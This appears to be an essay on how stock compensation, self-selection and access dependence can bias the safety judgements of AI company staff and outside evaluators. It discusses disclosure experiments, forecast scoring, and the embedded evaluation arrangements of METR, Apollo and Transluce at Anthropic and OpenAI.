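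Even a limit set in advance leaves room for judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Defining a threshold more precisely beforehand gives a company's stockholders less room to reinterpret it later.

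Remedies for the effect of pay would do little about self-selection. A company that barred Ruth from voting because of her stock, and replaced her with an equally hopeful colleague on a fixed salary, would get the same vote.

### Does it help to declare an interest?

Disclosing one's stock is easier than giving it up, but disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who could see the jar better. Advisers who earned more when people guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when people guessed high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did.

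The guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know about it. The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice, and because having given a warning made them feel freer to mislead.

Later research found that disclosure can also put pressure on the person being advised. *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, showed that when an adviser declares an interest, people can feel more pressure to follow the advice even though they trust it less, because refusing would look like an accusation. But disclosure can work if advisers can avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (2014), by Sah and Loewenstein, found that advisers were more likely to turn down a conflict of interest if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

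These experiments are mainly about what advisers say, whereas a pay effect changes what people believe. Karim can declare his stock honestly and still remember only the evidence in his company's favour. A rule that safety staff must publish their holdings might therefore help most if it led some of them not to hold any stock. Published holdings would not show whether employees were already optimistic when they joined. To show that, employees would have to disclose what they believed before joining, preferably from something they wrote at the time.

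### Reforms that backfire

Cutting pay can remove the effect of pay on employees' beliefs, but it can also leave a company with only its most convinced employees. Suppose generous pay attracts half of the people who could do the work. When they join, they put the chance of a good outcome at 70% on average, and owning stock then raises this to 76%. The company cuts pay until only the most optimistic 16% will work there. Pay no longer affects anyone's belief, but the average has risen to 80%.

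Replacing the stock with the same value in cash would be safer because it removes the financial stake without making the job less attractive to sceptics, who would value the cash more than the stock. But with no unvested stock to lose, some worried employees might leave sooner.

Anthropic's interview question about worthless stock seems meant to select people who care more about the mission than about money. Such screening could also backfire. Suppose half of a company's suitable applicants mainly want to help with its mission and put the chance of a good outcome at 80%, while the other half mainly want the money and put it at 64%. Suppose also that owning stock would raise the second group's estimates by 6 points and leave the first group's unchanged. If the company hired equally from both groups, its staff's average estimate would be 75%, but if it hired only the first group, the average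 would be 80%.

If the company hires equally from both groups, its staff will average 75%. If it hires only people who care about the mission, they will average 80%. A researcher would correctly find that pay had no effect on anyone's beliefs, but under the second policy the company would have lost everyone who arrived with doubts.

Screening for motives can make a company more optimistic or more pessimistic, depending on why its mission appeals to people. If the mission mostly attracts people who fear a catastrophe and put the chance of a good outcome at 50%, the company will become more pessimistic. An employer who screens for motives should therefore also find out what its recruits believe, and hire some who disagree with the rest.

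### How much to trust a builder's word

An outsider who hears a builder say that a new system is safe should discount the claim differently under each explanation.

If a builder is optimistic because of self-selection, her reasons may be sound, but the people with opposing reasons work elsewhere. The best response is to find those people. Suppose ten engineers receive job offers from an AI company. The five who accept put the chance of a good outcome at 80% on average, and the five who decline put it at 50%. Someone who asks only the engineers at the company will hear an average estimate of 80%, though the average for all ten is 65%.

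Those who declined to join the company can also explain why. Some will have had family reasons, which aren't evidence about AI. But if one of them spotted a flaw in the company's safety plan, a listener can ask the builder about it. If she has an answer, her reasons for optimism deserve full weight, however she came to work there.

A pay effect is harder to deal with because it distorts how the builder weighs the evidence. Asking more people doesn't help if they all own stock. Someone without a stake has to check the builder's reasons against the original test results, including any results the builder left out.

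A listener who can't check whether a system is safe should discount reassurance from an engineer with a financial stake more than a warning from the same engineer. Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An engineer with no stake would call 90% of safe systems safe, but also 20% of unsafe ones, so her approval raises the chance that the system is safe from 50% to 82% (90/110). An engineer with stock approves more readily, calling 95% of safe systems safe and 50% of unsafe ones, so his approval raises the chance to only 66% (95/145). But if he calls the system unsafe, there is a 91% chance he is right, slightly higher than the 89% for the engineer with no stake, because he has spoken against his own interest.

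### Is this a genetic fallacy?

A builder could fairly object to this discussion, because judging a belief by its origin instead of the evidence for it is a mistake, called the genetic fallacy. A critic would commit it by arguing that because the people who expect AI to go well own stock, AI will turn out badly.

Deciding how far to trust someone's word is a different question. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives no evidence about the room's temperature, even if the room may well be at 20 degrees. Anyone who learns that it is stuck should look for another thermometer rather than conclude that the room is cold.

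The origin of a belief stops mattering once the listener can check the argument for it. A mathematical proof is just as valid if its author owns stock in the company that published it. But builders' most important claims are often about systems that outsiders haven't seen. Outsiders then have to rely on the builders' testimony, so they need to know what might have influenced it. The same applies to critics whose careers depend on AI being dangerous.

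### Keeping score

Some remedies work whichever explanation is right. One is to have employees make forecasts that outsiders can later check. Suppose a company's staff give each of 50 safety projects an 80% chance of being ready on time, and only 30 are. If 80% had been right and the projects were independent, the chance of 30 or fewer being ready on time would be only about one in a thousand. Outsiders could then treat the staff's next 80% forecast as roughly 60%, without knowing whether self-selection or stock compensation had inflated it.

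Scoring can also be used to reward accuracy. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Forecasting 80% for the 50 projects gives an average score of 0.28, while forecasting 60% would have given 0.24. Since rewards for accuracy often failed to remove bias in the experiments, the record is probably more useful for correcting forecasts than for teaching people to make better ones.

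Someone outside the company should choose the questions, because staff may otherwise pick those on which they expect to look good. Forecasts of deadlines also can't show how well people judge catastrophes. A company's staff might be 20 points too hopeful about deadlines but have sensible views about the future of humanity, or the reverse.

### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluation is another remedy that suits both explanations, because evaluators can differ from staff both in the kind of people they are and in what they own. AI companies have begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

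The terms vary a good deal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the arrangements at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms.

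| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Limited access to training, tests and internal use |
| Limits on publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can redact certain kinds of sensitive information and decides what counts | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

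Anthropic's terms are more generous than its earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it did not remove anything.

Deeper access did not let the public see much more of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of this evidence could support more than one interpretation, and a stake influences judgement most in such cases. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR's is less biased,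 but readers still cannot check most of this evidence themselves.

At OpenAI, the dispute is about access. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee who has not been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Worried employees, whom evaluators most need to hear from, may be reluctant to speak on those terms. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

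In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

### Evaluators have something to lose too

Future access works like unvested stock. An evaluator that owns no shares and takes no fee still wants the company to invite it back, and gets nothing if the relationship ends. Bak-Coleman argues that the evaluators' standard for independence cannot deal with this pressure. The standard's question about employment also covers only current jobs, so METR could answer no even though one person on its November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

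Sorting affects evaluators as well. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who work in its offices. It says it may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable concerns, but it could also use this power to keep out people it finds awkward. The pool of evaluators as a whole is also narrow. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that many evaluation organisations share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. Much of their money comes from donors worried about existential risk, so evaluators may be more pessimistic than builders about outcomes but just as convinced that AI will soon be powerful.

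Gyges (2026) adds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has, and that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

So far the evaluators have been willing to criticise the companies. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, and Apollo criticised OpenAI with most of its four months still to run. Their reputations depend on that willingness. But nobody can see the criticisms an evaluator decided to soften, and a company that disliked a harsh report could choose another evaluator next time without giving a reason.

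Money is the easier part to fix. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. A shared fund would stop evaluators from depending on the company they assess for their income, but the company would still control their access.

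To remove that dependence, someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluators and decide how long they stay. A contract signed before the evaluators report anything could guarantee them several years of access, so a harsh first report could not shorten their stay. They might still worry about renewal. A law could go further and give a public body the right to send in evaluators. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.
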